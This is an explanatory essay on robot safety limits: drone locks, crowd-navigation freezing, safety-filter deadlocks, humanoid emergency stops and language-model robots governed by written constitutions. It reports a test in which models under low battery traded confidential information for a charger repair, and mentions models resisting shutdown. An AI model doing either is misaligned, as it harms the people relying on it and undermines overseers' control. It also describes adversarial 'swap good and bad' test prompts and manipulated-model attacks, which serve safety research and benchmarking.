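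The FAA's Remote ID rule requires drones to broadcast an identifier, much like a car's number plate. DJI, which now warns US pilots instead of blocking their flights, claims that Remote ID makes enforcement much easier. Commercial UAV News disagrees, citing technical limits and the likelihood that many older drones do not comply. Welsh confirmed that the rule does not require drones under 250 grams to broadcast, and Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* says that the Los Angeles drone may not have been broadcasting.

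Even when a drone's broadcast works, an officer still has to reach the pilot and ask them to land. The broadcast is therefore more useful for punishing the pilot than for clearing the airspace for a helicopter.

An emergency generator bypasses its trips on a signal from the plant, but no sensor on a drone can detect that a child is missing. Somebody has to vouch for the flight, and credentials let them do so before the emergency. Credentials have to cover a wide area to be useful, as in the Colorado letter, so a thief with one agency's drone and login could fly over any airport in the state. A manufacturer could reduce this risk by issuing licences that expire quickly and are each tied to a particular drone and pilot. It could also let verified responders unlock a zone outside their usual area immediately, with a review afterwards. This would resemble DJI's self-unlocking zones, except that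 the drone would have to accept the unlock without an internet connection.

The best design also depends on the place. Hollister asked why DJI had not kept its locks at the most sensitive sites, such as the White House. Welsh said the company had considered this but wanted responsibility to stay with the pilot. DJI's argument about delays is weak at such sites, because the agencies that fly near them are mostly local and could get credentials in advance. A warning or a self-unlocking zone is better over a wildfire, where crews may arrive from other states or countries at short notice and onlookers who haven't updated their drones won't get a new lock.

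## Robots that freeze or fall when a safety limit acts

A mobile robot can stop in open space, even without a geofence, because its safety software rejects every movement that would take it forward. A wheeled robot that does this gets in people's way and leaves its work undone. A two-legged robot may also fall over if the stop cuts its power.

### The freezing robot problem

In 2010 Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the freezing robot problem, a common failure of robots in crowds. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), Trautman explains that once a scene becomes complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, even though a usable path usually exists.

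The most obvious reason for a robot to freeze among pedestrians is that its predictions of their positions become less certain further into the future. Suppose a robot predicts each pedestrian's path separately from their current velocity, and its estimate of their sideways speed may be off by 0.6 metres per second in either direction. After one second, the person could be anywhere in a band 1.2 metres wide. After four seconds, the band is 4.8 metres wide, so one person approaching in a five-metre corridor could leave the robot no room to pass.

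Many researchers therefore tried to make the predictions more precise. This helps in a sparse crowd, but Trautman argues that it can't solve the problem in a dense one. If people were walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, it would find no gap even if it knew exactly where each of them was heading. The people would move apart to let someone through, but a planner that predicts each person separately treats their paths as fixed.

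His proof follows the same reasoning. If the paths are fixed, each additional person takes up more of a limited floor area, so the best route left for the robot can only get worse. Uncertainty about the paths leaves even less of the floor free. The proof shows that such a planner must fail at some crowd density, but it doesn't identify that density, and a robot in a quiet corridor may never encounter it. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) counts growing uncertainty as one cause of freezing but agrees that perfect predictions of individuals would not prevent it.

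### Predicting the robot and the crowd together

Trautman and Krause's remedy is to model how people and the robot make room for each other. For the robot and each person, their program builds a Gaussian process, which here is a probability distribution over whole paths. It then looks at combinations of paths, one for each person and one for the robot. It multiplies the probability of each combination by the following factor, once for every pair at every moment:

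1 − a × exp(−d² / 2w²)

Here d is the distance between the two, w is about as close as pedestrians normally come to each other, and a is a number slightly below 1. With a = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the two are in the same place, 0.40 at distance w and 0.99 at three times w. This makes combinations in which anyone collides very unlikely. In the most likely combinations, everybody bends their path a little. The robot takes one step along its own path in the most likely combination, observes the crowd and repeats the calculation.

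In the joint model, the robot and people both give way. If someone keeps walking straight at the robot, the new observations soon outweigh the expectation that they will step aside. Trautman rejects a simpler model in which people always give way, because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous.

Trautman first tested the method on video filmed from above a university doorway in Zurich. In ten scenes, he gave the program the same start and destination as a real pedestrian. Its paths averaged 370 pixels, compared with 378 for the pedestrians and 403 for a planner that predicted each person separately. The joint model's paths were only 2% shorter than the pedestrians', though Trautman calls the margin fairly large. The people in the video had made room for another person, so the test could not show whether they would do so for a robot.

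Trautman, Ma and colleagues later tested this in 488 runs, reported in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. A robot had to cross six metres of a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology among people getting lunch. If it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, an operator stopped the robot and the run counted as unsafe. The last column of the table gives an estimate, based on their results, of how each method would have done in the same mix of crowds as the first method.

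| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, adjusted for crowd density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Joint model | 89 | 28% | About 42% |
| Joint model that allows for several destinations | 108 | 19% | About 32% |

The adjustment matters because the planners were not tested in equally dense crowds. About 46% of the runs with separate predictions were at roughly 0.55 people per square metre or more, compared with 19% for the best joint model. Trautman and colleagues conclude that cooperation made the robot more than three times as safe. After adjusting for crowd density, the factor is closer to two. That estimate is uncertain because the best joint model had only five runs in the densest crowds, all of them unsafe.

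The planner with separate predictions often steered the robot along the walls, where it could not move precisely enough to avoid a collision. The joint model sent it into the crowd, where people made room. When its path was blocked, the robot stopped driving forward but kept turning in place to look for a gap. Trautman and colleagues think this helped, because people can't tell whether a motionless robot is waiting for them or switched off.

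The results may not hold in other places. Overhead cameras tracked the diners, signs at the door warned of a robot, and the operator stayed within a few metres, which probably influenced the crowd. A robot that relies on people stepping aside also needs them to see it and be able to move, and the person under the beam in the collapsed building cannot move.

Another approach is to keep the robot out of places where it might freeze. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians will leave the robot no way forward and steers it around that zone. The paper reports over 80% less freezing in challenging scenarios. The detour needs free space, so the method can do little in a corridor full of people from wall to wall.

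### How a safety filter causes a deadlock

Robots can also get stuck with nobody nearby and plenty of room to pass. This can happen when a safety filter alters the planner's commands. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula h that is positive when the robot is in a safe state, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. The filter picks the command u closest to the planner's command that satisfies

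dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The robot may approach danger, but more and more slowly as h gets smaller. With α = 1 per second, h can lose at most 63% of its value in any one second, so it never reaches zero.

Suppose a robot that can move in any direction has to get past a round pillar with a radius of one metre, and its goal is directly behind the pillar. The command u is simply the robot's velocity. If r is the robot's distance from the centre of the pillar in metres, the designer can use h = r² − 1. Driving straight at the centre with speed v reduces h at a rate of 2rv, so the filter requires 2rv ≤ r² − 1, or

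v ≤ (r² − 1) / 2r

The planner commands one metre per second towards the goal throughout, and the robot starts two metres from the centre.

| Distance from centre | h | Highest speed allowed | Time since start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 3 | 0.75 m/s | 0 s |
| 1.5 m | 1.25 | 0.42 m/s | 0.9 s |
| 1.1 m | 0.21 | 0.095 m/s | 2.7 s |
| 1.01 m | 0.0201 | 0.010 m/s | 5.0 s |

After ten seconds the robot is less than a tenth of a millimetre from the pillar and has almost stopped. It never goes around the pillar because the filter never adds sideways movement. The limit applies only to the part of the command that points at the pillar, so moving sideways would not allow a higher forward speed, and it would take the command further from the planner's. Nothing unsafe has happened, and both programs have worked as their designers intended.

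This deadlock happens only when the robot, the pillar and the goal are almost perfectly aligned. If the goal is two metres beyond the pillar's centre and the robot reaches the pillar one degree off the line, the planner's command has a small sideways part that the filter doesn't change. The robot would be ten degrees off the line about 3.5 seconds later and would continue round the pillar. Sensor noise or an uneven floor would usually free it.

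A flat wall is much more likely to trap a robot than a curved obstacle. Suppose the wall is four metres wide and the goal is two metres behind its middle. A robot that arrives one metre to the left of the middle receives a command pointing ahead and to the right. The safety filter removes the forward part, so the robot slides right until it is directly opposite the goal and stops there. Almost any robot that approaches the front of the wall ends up at the same point. *Real-Time Sensor-Based Feedback Control for Obstacle Avoidance in Unknown Environments* (2024) also finds that a robot can get past a strongly curved obstacle but gets stuck at a flat one. In its analysis, a stuck robot is on a straight line with the goal and the nearest point of the obstacle.

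Changing the filter's settings does not remove such points. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, prove that with this kind of filter the points always lie on the edge of the safe region, and that their positions do not depend on α or on the formula h used to describe that region. Raising α in the example would only bring the robot to the pillar sooner. The paper also shows that a filter can make some robots circle endlessly or drift further and further away, even if the planner alone would have brought them to the goal.

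### Ways out and what they cost

The simplest way to get a frozen robot moving is to steer it to one side. *Realtime Safety Control for Bipedal Robots to Avoid Multiple Obstacles* (2023) describes a two-legged robot that walks straight at an obstacle in front of its goal and stops at the obstacle's edge. Adding a small constant to its turning command gets it moving again. This works at a pillar, but shifting the robot 30 centimetres along a flat wall would achieve nothing, because the planner would send it back to the middle as soon as the shift ended.

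A program can also temporarily change where the robot is heading. *FORMULA* (2026), a method for robots moving in formation, detects a deadlock when the safety penalty dominates and a robot's speed is close to zero. It then shifts the planner's target position until the conflict eases. This helps only after the robot gets stuck, and such a detector might also mistake a sensible wait, such as letting someone pass, for a deadlock.

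Route planning can avoid the trap in advance. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025), which tested safety filters on four-legged and humanoid robots, acknowledges that filters that do not look ahead can cause deadlocks. Designers typically add a navigation layer that keeps the robot away from places where it would get stuck. In the wall example, the layer would send the robot to one end of the wall and then to the goal. To do this, it needs to know how far the wall extends. A warehouse robot can look that up on a map, but the tracked robot in the rubble often cannot.

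Other researchers have changed the filter itself. *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (2025) combines barrier functions with modulation, a technique that redirects the robot's velocity around an obstacle. The paper does not cover cases in which several limits conflict and no command satisfies them all, so a robot caught between two moving obstacles could still stop.

Engineers can require progress as well as safety by using a Lyapunov function, a number that measures how far the robot is from its goal and has to keep decreasing. At the front of the pillar, no safe command makes this number decrease at the required rate, so the program has no solution. *Handling Control System Uncertainty* (2026) therefore recommends a version that may break the progress rule when necessary. But Mestres and colleagues point out that designs of this type can create new stuck points, including some in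 the middle of the safe region, away from any obstacle.

Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) tune the planner and the filter together in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*. Their program simulates many trips and adjusts both to bring the robot closer to its goal, while ensuring that the planner would still work without the filter. In simulations, this removed points that had drawn in robots from the surrounding area and left them stuck. The method covers only linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes, so it does not cover walking robots.

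Chen and colleagues note that with an obstacle in the middle of the safe region, even the best tuning leaves one point where the robot can get stuck, though the slightest disturbance frees it. Some starting positions lead the robot round the left side of the obstacle and others round the right, and a robot exactly on the dividing line goes neither way. The robot could get past this too if its software stored a choice of side, as with the coin toss proposed earlier for the robot with two people to save.

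Preventing deadlock among several robots may require wider spacing. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) sets conditions that rule out deadlock but may require the filter to relax its limit slightly. The designer compensates by setting a larger distance than the robots need, which a narrow aisle may not have room for. If the robots must stay one metre apart and the relaxation could reduce the squared distance by 0.44 square metres, the designer has to set the distance to 1.2 metres, because 1.2² − 0.44 = 1.

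A route planner combined with a simple filter is probably the best choice for a robot with a good map, because the filter still works if the route is wrong. A robot without a map needs to detect when it has stopped making progress, and then change course by more than a small push would.

### A humanoid has to get down before its power goes off

A wheeled robot stays upright in a deadlock, and brakes hold a factory arm in place after a protective stop. The usual emergency stop is designed for machines like these. Under ISO 13850, the control system either cuts power to the motors immediately or brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts power. Both methods leave the motors unpowered, which is safe only if the machine is stable without power.

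A standing humanoid usually relies on its motors to constantly correct its balance. If they lose power and the joints go limp, its knees buckle. Brakes that locked every joint might keep the robot upright if both feet were under its weight, but it would topple in mid-stride. If a humanoid 1.7 metres tall fell with its body rigid, its head would hit the floor at about seven metres per second. Someone who pressed the emergency stop button to protect a colleague beside the robot could make it fall on the colleague.

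A better stop would have the robot sit or kneel before cutting the power. For those few seconds, its legs have to be fail-operational, meaning that the joint motors, tilt sensors and balance program must all keep working, whatever fault caused the stop. That makes the balance program part of the safety system, so engineers have to show that it is reliable enough for that role. If the balance program itself is faulty, the robot needs a fallback, such as a simpler program on a separate computer or a way of falling that does less damage.

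Energy is a smaller problem. A robot that uses 500 watts while it kneels for two seconds needs 1,000 joules, about a fiftieth of what a phone battery holds. A small reserve would be enough if the emergency circuit leaves it connected until the robot is down.

A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres in the two seconds the robot takes to kneel. If the robot has to be down before anyone can touch it, its sensors must detect people from more than 3.2 metres beyond the reach of its arms. Kneeling also requires a clear patch of floor. On a staircase, or with someone lying at its feet, the robot may be safer standing still with its motors on.

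The arms and legs may need different stops. If the robot's hand is crushing someone's fingers, two seconds is too long to wait, so the grip should release at once while the legs keep the body upright. But an arm holding up a slab, as in the earlier example, must not let go. The emergency button can't distinguish between these cases, so the designer has to decide in advance what each part of the body does when it is pressed during each task.

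### The planned standard

Existing standards do not settle these questions. According to a summary by BSI, the British standards body, of the proposal for a new standard, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots. The main standard for industrial robots leaves out the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial sites.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and that, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". These include machines on two legs, four legs or balancing wheels, but the standard applies only in workplaces closed to the public. It excludes home robots, remotely driven robots, and work underground or in nuclear environments. A second part will cover complete applications. ISO's summary does not specify how a robot should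 stop.

Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US robot trade association, told a conference that the project was approved in May 2025 and that publication was planned for around May 2028 (ZDNet Korea, 2026). More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. By June 2026, ISO's robotics committee was reviewing the text as a committee draft. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier involved in the work, lists the remaining steps as a wider round of comments and voting, then final approval. According to Novanta, the group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. A robot could then either kneel or stand still under power, but each manufacturer would have to prove that its method works.

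According to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026), China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, and an official expected more than 100,000 for the whole year. Many of these robots will therefore be in use before the standard exists, with whatever emergency stop their makers have chosen.

### Measuring safety and success together

A robot can avoid collisions by staying still. In the cafeteria experiment, a reactive planner drove straight towards the goal at the highest speed it calculated to be safe. Trautman and colleagues describe it as always safe, but in crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre it stopped moving forward and waited for the room to empty. It has no results at higher densities, so its average crossing time covers only the less dense crowds.

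The figures below are invented and describe three robots that each try to cross a busy hall 100 times within a time limit.

| | Never moves | Waits for gaps | Pushes through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived in time without a collision | 0 | 80 | 92 |
| Stopped short or ran out of time | 100 | 19 | 2 |
| Collided with someone | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The robot that never moves has the fewest collisions and the one that pushes through has the most arrivals, so to rank the robots on both measures, someone has to decide how many failed crossings are as bad as one collision. If that number is k, the total, measured in failed crossings, is 100 for the robot that never moves, 19 + k for the one that waits and 2 + 6k for the one that pushes through. Pushing through is best if k is below 3.4, waiting is best if k is between 3.4 and 81, and never moving is best if k is above 81.

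The right value of k depends on the robot's job. For a delivery robot, k is high because a late parcel matters much less than a bruised shin. For a robot carrying a defibrillator to someone whose heart has stopped, k might be below 1, because the person could die if the robot fails to cross. A single combined score hides this choice, so a test report should give all three rows and the density of the crowd.

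A stop can also cause harm, as when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, so the results should also include how long a robot spends in other people's way. *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* already evaluates a controller partly by how often the robot halts before reaching its target. If a humanoid falls after an emergency stop, that should count as a safety failure even if it hits nobody, because the next fall might hit someone.

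Tests also need to distinguish harm from a crossed limit. In one hardware trial in *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments*, the robot briefly left the region that its filter defined as safe but hit nothing. Counting this as a collision would encourage designers to define the safe region more loosely, but ignoring it would conceal the filter's failure to keep the robot inside.

Robots designed to keep learning after delivery could also achieve a perfect record by never changing. Nguyen and colleagues propose tracking how often an update makes a safety-critical skill worse, along with how fast the robot adapts, how much it forgets and the burden each change imposes while it is under way. A robot that rejected every update would score perfectly on the first measure, but its adaptation rate would be zero. The researchers found no benchmark designed for humanoids that keep learning after delivery.

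## Robots run by language models and given rules in words

The safety limits described so far were circuits, formulas or numerical scores. A robot run by a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can also follow limits written in plain English. In 2009 roboticists said they could not build Asimov's laws into a robot because they had no way to program an English sentence. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues recall that remark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) and note that developers can now give a model such rules directly.

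### From a request to a movement

The language model usually leaves control of the motors to other software. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes a common arrangement in which the model plans and communicates with people, while another program turns each step into joint angles and gripper positions. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains how this works with a Google DeepMind model. Developers give the model live video and a list of actions that the lower-level software can perform. The model picks an action, the software carries it out, and the model uses the video to judge whether the step is complete.

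For the tracked robot in the collapsed building, the list of actions might include driving to a point, gripping an object and calling the operator. The model could use the gripper to push the loose plug back in, even if nobody had programmed that repair. But it could not switch the tracks back on if the list had no action for that. Leaving an action out is a fairly firm limit, and an engineer can check it by reading the list. A robot that can grip things might still get around it by bridging the relay with a piece of wire.

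A constitution is a list of written rules that developers add before each request to the model. They can then use the model to check whether an instruction would break any of the rules. In an example from Sermanet and colleagues, the instruction was for a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model flagged this as breaking a rule about fire hazards and proposed turning off the stove first.

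A relay opens when a signal crosses a threshold, whatever is happening around the robot. It doesn't identify objects, so it can't misclassify them, but it also can't respond differently to a hand and a piece of fruit. A rule such as "avoid harming living things" has no threshold, so the model has to interpret it. In a live demonstration, the model correctly allowed someone to cut a banana and objected when the knife was next to a hand. On another occasion, it objected to cutting a banana because it classed the fruit as fragile. It also classed an egg as a living thing, which the researchers regard as a moral question on which people disagree.

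### Rules generated from injuries and altered photographs

Researchers can't put people in danger to test a robot's judgement, so Sermanet and colleagues generated dangerous situations for their ASIMOV benchmark, a large set of test questions. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, suggested changes that would make ordinary photographs of homes and offices risky, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the changes. Gemini then wrote several contexts for each picture, each with good and bad instructions. For example, picking up the chainsaw to cut a table leg is reasonable for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the table.

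Other questions came from 338,265 injury reports that US hospitals collected in 2023. Gemini turned the reports into situations where an action would make the injury more or less likely, such as slicing carrots without the guard on the slicer. The researchers also took some photographs for questions that a model could not answer from the text alone. For instance, whether to put a finger under an object depends on what the object is.

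While generating each situation, Gemini also wrote a rule that would prevent the harm, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. To build a constitution, a program went through thousands of these rules and added each one only if it didn't repeat or conflict with those already included.

Many rules were still too broad or too narrow, so the researchers had a model look for a situation in which following a rule would give a bad result, amend the rule to cover it, and repeat. For example, a robot that followed Asimov's First Law literally would refuse to perform life-saving surgery, because an incision is an injury. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm instead. The robot can then perform the surgery, but it has to judge which harm is greater, so the amendment leaves more to the model's interpretation.

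### What the constitutions changed

The benchmark measures how often the model agrees with people about whether an instruction is undesirable. The researchers also ran a harder version in which they told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey its constitution. This tests how much of the good behaviour comes from the constitution and how much from the model. All the results below are for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

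| Rules given to the model | Agreement with people | Agreement with good and bad swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three Laws after ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| 128 generated rules | 85.6% | 63.4% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds of amendment | 87.7% | 80.9% |

In normal conditions, the best-ranked constitution raised agreement by only about four percentage points. This figure may overstate the effect of the rules, because the model with no constitution had to answer the vaguer question of whether an instruction was undesirable. The rules made a much larger difference when the model's own values were unreliable.

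Amendment helped the generated rules but made Asimov's laws less effective. Sermanet and colleagues suspect that long, specific rules leave less to the model's own sense of good and bad. For example, a ban on leaving a fenced area means the same to a model with reversed values. Ten rounds of amendment expanded the generated rules from about 12,500 characters to 298,000, while Asimov's laws grew only to about 1,100, which fits this explanation.

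The researchers want people to review every constitution before anyone uses it. The best one is 298,000 characters long and would take more than three hours to read. A much shorter set of 32 amended rules averaged 82.3% across the two versions of the test, compared with 84.3% for the long one. The shorter set seems the better choice for most robots, because a reviewer could read it in under ten minutes and the model could process it faster.

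A score of 87.7% also doesn't distinguish needless refusals from missed dangers. Suppose a robot gets 200 instructions a day, two of them dangerous, and the model is wrong 12.3% of the time about both kinds. It would refuse about 24 harmless instructions a day and accept a dangerous one about every four days. Few factories would accept an interlock with these error rates, although the true rates could be lower because the benchmark concentrates on risky situations.

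### Robots from science fiction

In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) applied a similar method to fictional robots. They asked a language model to recall moments in 824 films, series, novels and scientific books when a robot or AI made an important decision. The model described each situation and wrote alternative decisions, which produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers.

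Three people rated the answers to 51 questions from six works, including "Runaround" and *The Terminator*. The main results cover the 189 answers on which all three agreed. The model's judgments matched theirs 79.4% of the time without a constitution and 95.8% with the best constitutions. The fictional machines' decisions matched the raters' preferences 21.2% of the time.

With a version of Asimov's Three Laws that had gone through one round of amendment, the model scored 95.8% on the normal test and 45% when the researchers told it to swap good and bad. The constitution that best resisted this instruction scored 92.3% with it and 91.5% without it. No constitution in the published comparison had the best score on both tests.

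The score for fiction is low mostly because writers need robots that make terrible decisions to tell a good story. The high scores are probably due in part to easy questions, because the researchers left out answers that divided the raters. The model also wrote the situations from memory and sometimes got the plot wrong, but this matters little if the invented situation is still a useful test.

The benchmark covers self-protection more than self-repair. None of the researchers' featured examples is about a robot repairing itself. The *WALL-E* example is about whether the robot should save a seedling, although in the film he does replace his own worn parts. In a separate analysis of 13,058 fictional moments, a language model attributed 5.1% of the bad decisions to self-preservation and 14.8% to misinterpreted orders.

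One generated rule, based on Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, allowed a robot to use violence against humans in immediate self-defence. During the amendment process, this permission was judged a loophole and eventually replaced with a ban on any self-defence that could put a human at risk. Taken literally, the new rule would stop a robot from raising an arm to block a blow if doing so might bruise the attacker. The rule has the same weakness as the strict ranking in the e-puck experiments, which put avoiding the slightest harm to a person above preventing the loss of the robot.

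The clearest case of self-sacrifice comes from a question based on *The Terminator*. In one possible answer, a defence computer that has become a threat to humanity disconnects from the network and shuts itself down. The three raters disagreed on whether this was desirable, so the main results exclude it. Their disagreement can't settle when a machine should sacrifice itself, but a robot's constitution would have to include an answer.

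### A robot that delivers butter

Judging a written situation is easier than acting in a real one. In October 2025, Sharrock and colleagues at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, tried six language models on a small wheeled robot with a camera and a tray. Each model could make the robot drive, turn, take photographs, go to a point on a map, return to its charger and exchange messages with people. The robot's main job was to deliver butter in an office.

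The researchers tested the full delivery and five parts of it, such as finding the parcels, working out which one held the butter and waiting for the customer to take it. Each model had five attempts at each task. Three people who didn't know the building in advance steered the robot with the same tools.

| Who controlled the robot | Full delivery | Waiting for pick-up | Average over six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
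| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 40% | 20% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| Grok 4 | 40% | 0% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| People | 100% | 67% | 95% |

The gap between people and models is too large to be chance, but the ranking of the models is uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts and Claude Opus 4.1 in 11. Even five successes in five attempts would be consistent with a true success rate as low as about 55%.

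None of the models noticed when the customer had moved away from the desk marked on the map. Some drove the robot down stairs until the researchers told them it had wheels. Even then, one model moved closer to some stairs to photograph them so it could warn people, misjudged the distance and drove over the edge. A written rule against using stairs would not have prevented this, because the model was trying to stay off them. A sensor that cuts power to the wheels at a drop would be more reliable.

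Sharrock and colleagues also tested whether a robot low on power would break a confidentiality rule to get its charger fixed. They let the battery run down, made the charger appear broken, and offered to fix it in return for confidential information from a laptop screen. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen, possibly without recognising that the document was confidential. GPT-5 refused to send a picture but revealed where the laptop was.

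The researchers report results for only these two models and don't say how many trials they ran. They also didn't report results for the same request with a full battery, so readers can't tell whether the low battery made any difference. Claude may have responded as it did because it failed to read the screen, and GPT-5 because it failed to recognize why the location mattered. Neither response is good evidence that a language model will break rules to keep its robot running.

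Some language models have resisted shutdown to finish a task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined one such setup and traced the resistance to unclear priorities.

### Newer models and harder tests

The butter-delivery scores are now mainly of historical interest, because newer models have replaced the ones tested and researchers have given the newer models harder jobs. In June 2026, Anthropic reported on three trials in which Claude Opus 4.7 programmed a robot dog by itself. The control program it wrote worked as intended. A month later, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) described tests of several models on robots including a robotic arm, a real four-legged robot and a simulated humanoid. In some tests, the models commanded the motors directly, with no lower-level program to turn their plans into movements.

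Safety tests have become harder too. The successor to the ASIMOV benchmark also tests whether a model respects the limits of a particular robot's body, such as how far it can reach or how much force it may use. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for regulating robots, every leading model tested violated such constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to consider the robot's body, the physics and camera images together. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so these results also come from an earlier generation of models.

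More recently, *LEASH* (2026) introduced RoboRisk, a benchmark for robots that plan and act in open surroundings, and reported harm rates between 9.06% and 76.92% across six models. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, but even the lowest rate is far too high for a robot near people, so the paper adds a separate safety layer that works with any model.

Google DeepMind released its Gemini Robotics 2 models in July 2026, along with another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. The benchmark tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). A model that asked for help every time would be safe but useless, and it could overload the people answering, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut.

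Hansen and Xu report that the new reasoning model stopped a humanoid when a person came close and resumed work by itself once the area was clear. In a factory cell, either a person at the reset button or sensors covering the whole danger zone would have to confirm that the area was clear. Here a language model judges this from video, so anyone out of the camera's view is at risk.

Speed is another concern. In a test where the model had to find the exact moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, its average error was 0.96 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 1.5 metres in that time, though the test didn't measure how fast the model reacts to people.

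Google DeepMind's information sheet for the model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids its use for safety-critical work, including any setting where safety procedures are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. A heavy humanoid working beside people seems to fit that description, so a company that uses the model there would need another system to protect those people.

### Fixed rules or judgement

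Supporters of fixed limits can point out that engineers can test them thoroughly. A technician can pull out the tracked robot's plug and confirm that the relay cuts the power. Dennis and colleagues could check their simple decision rule in every possible case. Nobody can list every scene and sentence that a language model might encounter, so testers have to rely on samples. To be 95% confident that a model makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than one in 1,000 situations, they would need about 3,000 varied tests without one. They would have to repeat the tests after updating the model.

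The case for judgement is that the people who write a fixed rule can't foresee everything. The relay on the tracked robot responds to a loose plug the same way in rubble as in a workshop. A language model could take into account that someone is under a beam and that no technician can get in. Sermanet and colleagues also accept that no constitution can cover every case, so a model still needs common sense to apply one.

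They nevertheless prefer a written constitution to common sense alone. People can read it, argue about it and change it, and the same text can guide several different models. The rules can also be adapted to where the robot works. A factory might require a robot to freeze whenever people are near, while a hospital needs robots that work among patients. These are good reasons to write the rules down, but a written rule is still less dependable than a relay, because the model may misunderstand the rule or the scene.

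The disagreement is partly about which decisions need judgement. A fixed limit is better than a model at determining whether an arm is moving too fast beside a person, because speed can be measured. Whether a rescuer would want the robot to risk a motor depends on the situation, which no single sensor can capture. A designer can therefore let a model decide about the motor without giving it control of the speed limit.

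### Combining them in layers

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a hazard must pass through every slice to cause an accident. One layer checks what an instruction means, another limits what the robot's body can do, and a third covers how people operate the robot.

Sermanet and colleagues propose adding a separate "safety brain" between the main model and the robot's controls. It would check each instruction against the constitution and block any that broke it. They did not build the whole system, but they tested the check on seven dangerous driving commands from a model that an attacker had already manipulated. Without a constitution or special prompting, the checking model caught five of the seven. With one amended constitution, it caught all of them. The test included no safe commands,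 so a checker that rejected everything would have done equally well.

Extra safety checks, like extra sensors that can each stop a machine, let fewer hazards through but cause more unnecessary stops. They help less if one problem can disable several of them. A dirty camera would impair every check that relies on it, so a second language model checking the same video is a weaker safeguard than a force sensor or a laser scanner with its own circuit.

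On the tracked robot, the language model would propose an action and a separate model would check it against the constitution. A safety filter would then limit the movement's speed and force, and the relay would cut the power if the motor signal failed. If each layer can only add restrictions, the language model can't switch off the relay by mistake. But the robot also stays stuck beside the person under the beam, even if the language model produces good reasons for moving.

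To let the model's judgement help, the designers would have to build a less restrictive option into the hardware. For example, after a fault the relay could allow the tracks to crawl at 0.1 metres per second with a limit on the current. The model would report that someone is trapped, and the operator would approve the crawl by radio. The robot would then reach the person forty metres away in under seven minutes. If the model had mistaken a coat for a person, the robot might ruin a motor unnecessarily, but it still couldn't go faster than the hardware allowed.

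Designers must decide in advance whether the model may start the crawl by itself if the radio link fails. Allowing this would be reasonable if the robot can detect contact and stop before it crushes anyone. If it can't, even a slow robot could injure a rescuer lying in its path, so the relay should wait for a person's approval.
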